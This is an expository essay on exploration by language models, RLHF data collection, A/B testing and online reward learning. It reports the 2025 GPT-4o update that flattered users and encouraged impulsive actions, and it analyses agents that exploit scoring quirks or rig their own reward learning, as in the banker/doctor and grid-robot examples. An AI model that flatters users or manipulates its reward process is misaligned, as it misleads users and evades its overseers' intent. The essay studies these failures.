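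These guarantees require the human to follow a prescribed algorithm, which ordinary users won't do. They also assume that the assistant sees the reward after every round, so it never has to infer from a user's thanks whether it did well.

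## Do language models explore when they should?

Researchers can turn a language model into a bandit agent using only a prompt. They describe the options, list the results so far and ask the model which option to try next. They then add the result of its choice to the prompt and ask again. Because they know which option is best, they can calculate the model's regret and compare it with that of standard rules such as upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling.

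Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues ran early tests of this kind in *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), and later studies have reused their prompts and measures. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), Chen, Chen and colleagues summarise the early findings that most models relied on what they already knew and explored too little, although GPT-4 did better with certain prompts. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on bandit tasks. This helped, but less than training them to copy the choices of a good exploration algorithm.

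### Two measures of exploration

A strategy that usually does well can have low average regret even if it occasionally fails completely, so researchers also use two diagnostics from Krishnamurthy and colleagues' study. The greedy frequency is the share of rounds in which the model picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. The suffix failure rate is the share of runs in which the model never picks the best arm after a given round.

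Chen and colleagues calculated both for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a task with five arms and 300 rounds. They ran each agent 64 times.

| Agent | Average reward | Picks the best arm | Picks the arm that looks best | Never picks the best arm after round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 25% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 79% | 85% | 0% |
| Upper confidence bounds | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 5% |
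| Qwen, before bandit training | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0% |
| Qwen, trained on the rewards | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 5% |
| Qwen, trained to match upper confidence bounds | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 9% |

An agent that has found the best arm should pick it most of the time, so a high greedy frequency isn't necessarily a fault. The upper confidence bound rule picked the arm that looked best in 95% of rounds. Before its bandit training, Qwen wasn't greedy enough. It never abandoned the best arm, but it chose an arm that looked worse in about a third of rounds, and it earned the least.

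The greedy rule abandoned the best arm in a quarter of its runs, yet its average reward was about the same as Thompson sampling's. Over 300 rounds, the reward it gained by exploring less roughly offset the reward it lost in those runs. Whether a model explores too little therefore depends on how many choices it will make and on whether its users care about the average result or the worst one.

### Why training made a model greedier

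The last row of the table comes from Chen and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train Qwen to imitate the upper confidence bound rule. During training, the model received a reward of 1 when its choice matched the rule's and 0 otherwise. The trained model got a higher average reward from the arms than the rule did, but it abandoned the best arm in 6 runs out of 64, compared with 3 for the rule. That difference could be chance, but every trained version had some of these failures and the untrained model had none.

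The model's written reasoning suggests a cause. The original rule adds a bonus of C√(ln t/n) to the average of an arm that the agent has tried n times by round t. In 98% of its explanations, the trained model instead used

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n+1)}{n}}$$

The model's formula leaves out the round number t. If C is 0.5 and the agent has tried an arm five times, the arm's bonus under the original rule is 0.44 in round 50 and 0.53 in round 300, and it keeps growing until the agent tries the arm again. Under the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.30, so an arm with a few bad early results may never get another trial.

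Chen and colleagues argue that the training reward encouraged this change. Late in a run, the original rule almost always picks the arm that looks best, so a model can match most of the rule's choices by being greedy. The few exploratory choices have little effect on the total reward.

Chen and colleagues also trained another version of the model on worked examples of the original formula. When all the rewards in those examples were 0 or 1, the model often made arithmetic errors on tasks with negative rewards, and its worst results on those tasks were poor.

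### Committing early to one helper

An agent that delegates work has to find out which helpers are reliable. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had models assign each of 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to one of two simulated peers. Peer A answered correctly 60% of the time and peer B 50%. The prompt included each peer's record and a note that a peer with few attempts might need more testing.

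Choi and colleagues ran the test 30 times with each of three models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. All three tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds and give it nearly all the remaining questions. In many runs they chose the worse peer. GPT-5 spread its choices somewhat more widely than the other two, but it also often settled early.

Some wrong choices are unavoidable in this test, because even if an agent gave each peer 25 questions, the worse peer would have the better record about 20% of the time. The models rarely tried the other peer at all, which is stronger evidence of too little exploration than their wrong choices are.

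Qwen often gave nearly every question to peer A, even when A was right only 10% of the time and B was right 50% of the time. Choi and colleagues attribute this to overreacting to early results. But A would soon have built up a poor record, so Qwen may also have favoured the peer whose name came first.

In a second experiment, four models answered difficult science questions, and each could consult another model before revising its answer. GPT-5 consulted the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in 294 of 297 interactions. This may have been reasonable, since the other two models were also small, but GPT-5 consulted them too rarely to compare the three.

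### How the names of options affect exploration

A standard bandit algorithm ignores the names of its arms, but a language model reads them. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how much the names matter, using a task with three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25. In the simplest version, each arm paid the same amount every time, so trying each arm once was enough to find the best. The arms had either random names, such as "f4tjo5", or the names "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In the misleading condition, "Highest" paid 25 and "Lowest" paid 75.

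The table shows regret on a scale from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst.

| Agent | Random names | Accurate ranks | Misleading ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Upper confidence bounds | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Trying an arm called "Highest" first is reasonable, but a model that has tried nothing else can't tell whether the arm's payoff of 25 is high. The payoff therefore doesn't contradict the name, and a model that trusts the name will keep choosing that arm without trying the others, like the greedy assistant in the reply-style example.

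Less explicit names also affected regret. In a version where the model recommended clothes to a user, Gemini's regret rose from 0.15 with random names to 0.56 when the items that sounded most suitable gave the lowest rewards.

The models also explored more when all the payoffs were negative. Arms that pay −25, −50 and −75 differ by the same amounts as arms that pay 75, 50 and 25, so a standard algorithm would treat the two tasks alike. The models seem to have treated any positive payoff as good enough. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so the smaller differences may not be reliable, but the effect of misleading ranks on the two open models is very large.

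### Exploring unfamiliar environments

Many agents have to learn how an environment works before they can act usefully in it. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this in three text-based simulations: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. They gave each model up to 100 steps and no task, and told it to find out as much as it could. They then measured exploration coverage, which is the share of locations, objects and possible actions on a fixed list that the model had discovered.

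Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% of the list on average and GPT-4.1 covered 49.3%. Three small open models covered between 22% and 31%. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%, even though it raised the model's success on those tasks from 23% to 74%. Qwen2.5-7B's coverage fell from 22.2% to 12.6%.

Part of the drop may come from stopping early. After task training, Qwen2.5-7B used 7 to 12 of its 100 steps, compared with 37 to 63 before. A model that has learned to stop when it finishes a task may also stop quickly when it has no task. Still, the training didn't teach these models to investigate an environment.

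Ye and colleagues also gave each model's notes to the original Qwen3-4B, which then attempted tasks in the same environments. Compared with having no notes, Claude Opus 4.5's notes raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by 8.6 percentage points, while notes from its own short, repetitive exploration lowered it by 2.2 points.

*OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks that require the agent to work out hidden rules. In one of them, the agent has to turn on every light in a network, where switching one light may change others. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded in 44% of attempts, compared with 82% for humans. When given the rules, the strongest models succeeded almost every time, so the main difficulty was discovering the rules.

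The researchers then read 47 of Gemini's failed attempts across the benchmark. They judged that 38 involved a failure to explore, usually because the model settled on a poor strategy without testing alternatives. They also found memory problems in 27, repeated useless actions in 13 and poor planning in only 2. Many attempts had more than one problem, so failure to explore may not have been the decisive cause in all 38.

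The set-up may have made these problems worse. At each step, the model's input included its past actions and their results but not its earlier reasoning, so it had to work out again which explanations it had already rejected.

### Games with an unstated goal

In the bandit experiments, the researchers told the model what counted as a reward. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, players have to find out by playing what the controls do and what counts as winning. Humans can solve all of the games.

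Scores have risen quickly. At release, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

The same model scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models. But the gap suggests that many of the remaining failures came from losing track of information, and that the model could already take the actions needed to find it.

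A game score depends on memory, planning and control as well as exploration, so it can't show how much each has improved. In an older test, for example, *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o play Atari games from screenshots without being told the rules. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, GPT-4o worked out that it should fetch a key, but it scored 0 because it couldn't control the timing of its movements.

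Games like these also give a player a reason to keep experimenting, because it can usually see that it hasn't won. A bandit agent that earns a tolerable reward has no such sign that it could do better. An assistant whose users seem fairly satisfied is in much the same position. Success at ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't show that a model would look for a better style of reply.

### Which findings still apply?

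The strongest language models can now explore an unfamiliar environment. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage of 89.5% is strong evidence of this, and the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores makes it untenable to claim that language models in general can't explore.

Early commitment under noisy rewards has lasted longer. Models from 2024 showed it, and Choi and colleagues still found it in GPT-5. Their delegation test did not include GPT-6 Astra or any other model of similar ability, so it is unclear whether the problem persists. Repeating the test on such a model would be a cheap and easy way to find out.

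Austin and colleagues tested misleading names on two 32-billion-parameter models and a light version of Gemini, but not on a flagship model. The effect was much weaker in Gemini but still present, and they suspect that it may grow stronger as tasks become more complex.

The two findings about training come from models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.5 shows that a capable agent can also explore widely, but Ye and colleagues could not compare it before and after task training. Such training might also narrow exploration in large models, even if they explore much more to begin with. *OdysseyArena*'s failure analysis covers only Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Newer models would probably do better, given their progress on ARC-AGI-3, but we can't tell from the analysis which kinds of failure would remain.

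### Can prompts, summaries or training fix the problem?

Small changes to a prompt can affect how much a model explores. Sasso and colleagues told models to maximise reward either "by pulling the arm" most likely to succeed or "by finding out which arm" that was. The second wording led to more exploration. With it, GPT-4 did about as well as the standard algorithms when two arms' chances of success differed by at least 0.4, but worse when they differed by 0.2.

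However, a general instruction to explore doesn't specify how much to explore. Austin and colleagues found that warning models that names might be misleading and telling them to explore usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were accurate. In Choi and colleagues' test, the models settled early even though the prompt included a reminder to consider how often they had tried each peer.

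Summaries of past results help too. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that models did better when given the number of pulls and average reward for each arm than when given a raw list of results. But models still explored poorly in the later bandit and delegation tests, where the prompts included such summaries. A summary reduces the arithmetic a model has to do, but the model must still determine how much weight to give to uncertainty.

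Choi and colleagues separated that decision from the calculation in an easier version of their test, where one peer was right 60% of the time and the other 40%. They counted how often Qwen2.5-7B ended up mostly using the worse peer.

| Help given to the model | Runs that ended on the worse peer |
|---|---|
| Instructions and past results | 50% |
| The upper confidence bound formula as well | 23% |
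| Scores already calculated from the formula | 0% |

With only instructions and results, the model did no better than chance. It chose well when given the scores, so its main weaknesses were choosing a strategy and carrying out the calculation.

If the model only has to follow a score, a developer could let a bandit algorithm choose directly. In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) convert text into numbers and pass these to ordinary bandit algorithms. They find that this often matches or beats asking a language model to choose, and costs far less. Language models still did better on some tasks where the reward depended on the meaning of the text. Both approaches require a fixed set of options and a measurable reward, which an assistant writing open-ended replies may not have.

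Training works best when it rewards exploration directly. Ye and colleagues alternated ordinary tasks with sessions that rewarded the model for the share of the checklist it discovered. This raised Qwen3-4B's task success from 74% to 77%, and to 80% when it could also explore before starting. In failed attempts, the share of repeated actions fell from 63% to 25%. The trained model also did better when the researchers moved objects or changed the rules of the household simulation.

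This method requires someone to list in advance what the agent should discover. This is feasible for the contents of a simulated kitchen but much harder for a user's preferences, because a developer who could list them all would have little need for the agent to explore.

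## How do AI developers learn what users want?

A developer can't list its users' preferences in advance, so it estimates them from people's judgements of answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model to these choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, and then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. After release, the developer watches how users respond and adjusts the next version.

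An error at any stage carries into the next. The reward model predicts what raters pick, which may differ from what helps them. After release, the developer again has to infer what users wanted, this time from ratings and return visits.

### Why old comparisons are a poor guide to new answers

In offline RLHF, the developer collects all the comparisons at the start, using answers from one model. Suppose that model's answers are between 100 and 300 words long, and raters tend to pick the longer one. The reward model may learn that longer is better, which is accurate within that range. Training then pushes the language model towards 1,000-word answers, which the reward model scores even higher, although raters haven't judged any answers of that length.

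A developer can correct this by collecting new comparisons as the model changes. If raters dislike the first 1,000-word answers, the developer can update the reward model before the language model has moved far toward answers of that length. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested four ways of collecting comparisons.

| Method | Model that writes the answers | Pair that the rater sees |
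|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model throughout | Two random answers |
| Periodic | The latest retrained model, replaced every 25,600 choices | Two random answers |
| Online | The current model, updated every 64 choices | Two random answers out of sixteen |
| Information-directed exploration | The current model, updated every 64 choices | The two answers out of sixteen whose comparison is most uncertain |

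Retraining more often improves the periodic method's results but requires more computing, because the method trains both models from their starting points each time. The online methods avoid this by adjusting the existing models slightly after each batch.

Online collection keeps the data relevant but still leaves exploration to chance. If the best kind of answer to a prompt appears once in a thousand samples, two random samples will include it only 0.2% of the time. Sixteen samples will include it 1.6% of the time, but a rater will see it only if the algorithm selects it from the sixteen.

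### Choosing which answers to compare

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score without indicating how reliable it is. Asghari and colleagues added 100 small scoring networks that share the large model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. Each network combines a fixed random part with a part that learns from the raters' choices. The learned parts bring the scores together where there is enough data, but the random parts keep them apart where data is scarce, so disagreement among the networks indicates that a score is less reliable. The extra networks increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

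For each prompt, the language model writes sixteen answers, which make 120 possible pairs. Each network z gives a probability that a rater would prefer answer y to answer y′. The algorithm then sends the rater the pair for which these probabilities vary most:

$$\arg\max_{y,\,y'} \mathrm{Var}_z\big[\,p(y \text{ over } y' \mid z)\,\big]$$

The variance distinguishes a lack of knowledge from a toss-up. If all 100 networks give a probability of 0.5, the variance is zero, and the rater's choice would be no evidence for one network over another. If half give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.16, and whichever choice the rater makes, one half will have given it nine times the probability that the other half did.

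In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about water in food is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

This rule is designed only to reduce uncertainty, so it could waste some questions, just as the lunch-ordering assistant does when it asks about water at a restaurant that sells only one kind. Drawing all sixteen answers from the current model limits the waste, because raters compare only answers that the model might give. A poor answer also does little harm, since the rater only judges it and doesn't have to rely on it.

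### Why training collapsed, and how a small change prevented it

Models trained with earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. A developer can return to a version saved before the collapse or delay it by making smaller updates, but Asghari and colleagues found that both worked less well than their solution, which they call an affirmative nudge.

In the ordinary update, the training signal for an answer is the probability that it beats the other answer, minus 1/2. If the reward model gives the first answer a probability of 0.8, training pushes its probability up with a strength of 0.3 and the second answer's down with the same strength. The nudge adds a small positive number ε to both signals:

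$$\text{signal}(y) = p(y \text{ over } y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

With an illustrative ε of 0.05, the signals become +0.35 and −0.25. Asghari and colleagues show that this prevents the collapse but don't explain why. One plausible reason is that making an answer less likely must make other text more likely, possibly text the model would never normally write. A net push towards the answers it does write would counteract this.

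### What the experiment measured and what it extrapolated

Asghari and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model on up to 200,000 choices. They measured how often its answers to 1,000 new prompts beat those of the original model. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what offline RLHF achieved with 200,000. They say earlier work on active exploration reported gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

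The paper's claim of a 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. It predicts that a million choices with the new method would match a billion with offline RLHF, but the experiment went no further than 200,000 with either. For each method, Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve for the win rate w after n choices,

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

and extended it. The offline curve has to extend to 5,000 times the largest amount of data they collected. The prediction is also sensitive to the exponents. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, the exponent b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million choices would be about 230.

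The raters were simulated. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored both answers, and the simulator chose between them at random, with probabilities set by the Bradley–Terry formula. The new algorithm's reward model uses the same formula, so the simulated raters' errors matched its assumptions exactly. Real raters have different tastes, get tired and sometimes reward a confident tone.

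The same simulator determined the final win rates, so a language model that learned to exploit a quirk in the simulator's scoring would have appeared to improve. The tenfold gain is good evidence that a developer can learn a complicated, fixed standard of judgement from far fewer comparisons, but it doesn't show that people would find the resulting model more helpful.

### Adding a bonus for unfamiliar answers

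An alternative approach adapts the idea behind upper confidence bounds. When training the reward model, the developer adds a bonus meant to give unexplored answers higher scores, so that the language model tries them. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that a common form of this bonus doesn't work.

The problem comes from a penalty that developers use to keep the language model close to a reference model, usually the one it started from. If π(y) is the probability that the language model gives answer y and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, training maximises

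$$J(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The common bonus rewards the reward model for making the highest achievable value of J as large as possible. This is meant to produce optimism: where the data leaves room for doubt, the reward model should give an answer a high score.

But any reward function can be written as β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + c, where π is the best language model for that reward and c is the same for every answer to the prompt. Substituting this into J cancels the logarithms and leaves only c. Raising every answer's score equally therefore increases the bonus without changing the reward model's predictions about comparisons or which language model is best, so the bonus has no effect on exploration.

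With some other penalties, the bonus is counterproductive. If the penalty is based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, the bonus raises an answer's probability with a strength proportional to √(π_ref(y)/π(y)). If two answers are equally likely under the current model but the reference model gives one of them 100 times as often, the bonus pushes that answer's probability up ten times as strongly. On its own, this bonus would turn the language model back into the reference model.

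Li and colleagues propose that a bonus should instead most strongly encourage answers that past models have rarely given. They add a term to the reward that depends on the reference model's probabilities and offsets the pull towards familiar answers. They report that this method generally outperformed training without a bonus, and that its best version beat several earlier bonus methods. It also produced more of the answers that the reference model rarely gives, without requiring additional sampling.

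Rarity is only a rough guide to uncertainty, though. A model may rarely give an answer because raters have never judged anything like it, or because it is obviously nonsense. An ensemble can distinguish these cases if it has learned from enough examples of nonsense. Li and colleagues don't measure uncertainty directly because they think doing so takes too much computation for large language models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* measures it with small networks, which suggests that the computation needn't be prohibitive.

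It is less clear how well such networks measure uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compared four methods: ensembles of small networks, ensembles of adapters that modify the whole model, random dropout of parts of the model, and a Bayesian calculation for the final layer. It trained them on three sets of human or AI preferences and scored them for being confident when right and unsure when wrong. The Bayesian calculation did best in most settings but fell behind the ensembles of small networks on one dataset.

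The starting model mattered more than the method. Small networks and the Bayesian calculation did much better when built on a model that had already learned to predict preferences than on a general-purpose one, which most earlier studies had used. The scores improved by smaller amounts as models got larger, which the study attributes to overconfidence. The study didn't test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better language models after training.

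### Release as an experiment

Comparisons before release can't show how people will use a model over weeks, so developers also run A/B tests, in which some users get a new version and the rest keep the old one. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested updates to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI first put candidates through automated evaluations and safety checks, and had expert testers try them. It then gave promising versions to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their patterns of use.

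On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that had passed this process. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The new reward also weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

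Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It decided to trust the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

Bayes' rule shows why the favourable test should have done little to reduce this worry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had thought there was a 10% chance that the update was sycophantic. Users might well like a model because it is more helpful or because it flatters them, so if a good A/B result was 80% likely in either case, it would have left the probability at 10%. If testers had a 60% chance of finding a sycophantic model odd and a 10% chance of finding any other model odd, their comments that this one seemed odd would have raised the probability to 40%.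 Even a large sample of users can show very precisely that people like a model without showing why.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the decision in more detail, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and tested the best few on users. Four employees said that users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for the model's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and praised users too readily. After the release, OpenAI concluded that it had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

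Restoring the March version didn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was also sycophantic, but OpenAI wanted to keep that version's improvements in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behavioural concerns even when A/B tests look good, and to add evaluations for sycophancy. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which could help if a user enjoys flattery at first but later regrets acting on it. But long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure, and it is tempting to measure continued use instead.

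### Do A/B tests select for keeping users?

A developer that releases only the updates that make users more likely to return is selecting for whatever brings them back, even if nobody intends to make the model habit-forming. An update can do this by making the model more useful, but also by making it flatter people, end every answer with another question, or avoid admitting ignorance so that users don't try a competitor. Changes like these may be easier to make than real improvements.

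Selecting updates by return rate doesn't necessarily make a model less helpful. Suppose candidate updates vary in how helpful and how habit-forming they are, and the return rate depends on the sum of the two. If the two qualities are independent and normally distributed, and the habit-forming quality has twice the standard deviation, then 80% of the winner's expected advantage in return rate comes from being habit-forming. The winner is still more helpful, on average, than the average candidate. It would be less helpful on average only if the correlation between the two qualities were below −0.5.

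Some evidence suggests that the return rate matters to OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it had become an important measure by April 2025. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a target of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A spokesperson said that OpenAI looks at whether people come back because it shows that they find ChatGPT useful enough to return.

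For many users, it is reasonable to interpret more use as a sign of benefit, since people do stop using tools that don't help them. But people can also use a tool more without being better off. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused the harm, because lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more. Even so, a developer can't treat more use as evidence that users are better off.

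An A/B test also gives developers little information for shaping a model. A decision between two versions conveys at most one bit, and a choice among five at most about 2.3 bits. Training directly on users' choices is far more powerful. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their preferences. According to people who worked on the model, early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, and they greatly increased daily use.

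These accounts come mostly from unnamed employees and concern one company and one family of models. They suggest that the A/B test in April 2025 failed to catch the sycophancy more than it created it. Training on what users liked had already produced a flattering candidate model, and the test was poorly suited to rejecting that model because it also relied on what users liked.

The Journal also reported that Altman called for "better use of user signals" in a December 2025 memo. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had adjusted its training to keep such feedback from having too much influence and that it balances the feedback with expert review.

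Some users did want GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, complaints about the new model's colder tone led the company to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of users still chose it every day shortly before its planned retirement in February 2026, and that some were protesting the retirement. Their loyalty is strong evidence of what they preferred, but it doesn't show whether the model was good for them. It also shows how hard it is to choose one default for people with different tastes, which OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement on the episode.

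### Repeated release as an unstated reward function

Users can influence later models even if a developer never trains on their ratings. People post only some of a model's answers online, and developers collect text from the web to train the next model. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove that training on answers selected this way is a form of reinforcement learning.

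The proof uses REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters θ in proportion to

$$R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y)$$

Here R(y) is the reward for answer y, and the second factor is the direction that makes the answer more likely. If R is 1 for answers that someone shares and 0 for the others, the unshared answers drop out, and the update has the same direction as ordinary training on the shared ones. This still holds when some answers come from earlier models, as long as each answer is weighted by how likely the current model is to give it. The reward function is therefore whatever determines which answers people share, although nobody wrote it down.

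Corrêa and colleagues tested the effect with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on three kinds of planning puzzle. The model attempted 1,000 puzzles of each kind, a program kept the correct solutions, and the researchers trained the next generation of the model on them, preferring the shortest solution to each puzzle. After five generations, the model solved about three times as many puzzles as the original in two of the kinds and five times as many in the third. It also found longer plans than the original, so it had learned more than how to format its answers.

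In this experiment, the selection was accurate because a program checked every solution. Real users also share answers for being funny, impressive or flattering, and they rarely post the private advice that helped them most. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such selection could work against a model's safety training, and that its biases could accumulate over generations of models. They didn't test either possibility with real users. The size of the effect would depend on how much of the next model's training data is shared answers and how the developer filters it. A developer could look for the bias by comparing the answers people share with a random sample of all its model's answers.

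## When does an agent gain by influencing what it learns?

Most of the methods covered so far assume that the agent can discover a user's preferences but not change them. That assumption doesn't hold for training on ratings, because the model's own answers help to determine the ratings. If an agent maximises reward while still learning the reward function, it can score well either by doing what that function rewards or by steering the learning towards a function that is easier to satisfy.

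Suppose an assistant asks a user what standard a report should meet, then aims to meet it. The user would send a rough draft back in the morning but accept it when tired in the evening. An assistant that waits until the evening to ask will learn a lower standard and meet it with less work.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents of this kind. If h is everything the agent did and observed, its score is

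$$\text{score}(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R(h)$$

Here P(R | h) is the probability the learning process assigns to reward function R after h. The agent can raise its score by earning more reward under a function that is already likely, or by raising the probability of a function that gives higher rewards.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

In the paper's running example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. The banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, because a banker's rewards are easier to get. Whether asking counts as learning depends on what the parents would say.

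| What the parents would say | What the child can influence | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with banker and doctor equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Banker or doctor with equal probability, independently of each other | Which answer counts if they disagree, but not the odds | Influenceable but unriggable |
| The mother banker and the father doctor, as the child knows | Which career it "learns" is right | Riggable |

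A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts outside the agent's control determine how likely each reward function is, so the agent can only discover those facts. It is riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it will end up with on average.

In the middle row, one parent would say "banker" and the other "doctor", so no fact about the world determines which career is right. But the child doesn't know which parent would give which answer, so it can't steer the result toward either career.

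An unriggable process can still give an agent a reason to tamper with its reward. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent's reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Whether or not it does, it has a 1/2 chance of being rewarded for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent gets its reward when its own side loses, which is much easier to arrange than a win.

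Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process is equivalent, on average, to an uninfluenceable one in a large enough set of possible worlds. This offers limited reassurance, because the facts the agent then learns about can be strange. In the middle row, for example, the equivalence holds only if both parents saying "banker" implies a reward of 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function.

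### Losing reward whatever the goal is

Now suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 under both reward functions.

| | Banker reward | Doctor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better under either reward function. But asking the mother makes the banker function the one that counts, so the child compares a reward of 9 for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, and asks the mother.

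Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it. A riggable process doesn't always lead to it. If both careers were worth 10, for example, the child would ask the father. But for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the agent's best policy sacrifices reward under all of them. Relabelling replaces each candidate with another in a way that preserves averages, and leaves the learning rule unchanged. A riggable process therefore avoids this failure only if the rewards happen to have suitable values.

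The paper also includes simulations of a robot in a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. The money is worth 10 under the banker function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. A robot that hasn't asked either parent gives each function a probability of 1/2.

When both parents would say "doctor", the robot learned to go straight for the money without asking. This was worth 4.9 by its own scoring, while asking the nearer parent would have left it with at most 0.7. By the doctor standard, going for the money earned −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. For an ordinary agent, the value of information is never negative, but here an answer could change the standard the robot used to judge its options, so it did better by its own measure by not asking.

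When the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the robot asked the mother even though her answer was never in doubt. It walked to her and back before collecting the money, so it earned 9.5 instead of 9.9.

### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The developer picks a default policy and defines the right reward function as the one the process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. In their example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that people would have written had they never turned it on, it learns nothing about that reward from a message it wrote itself.

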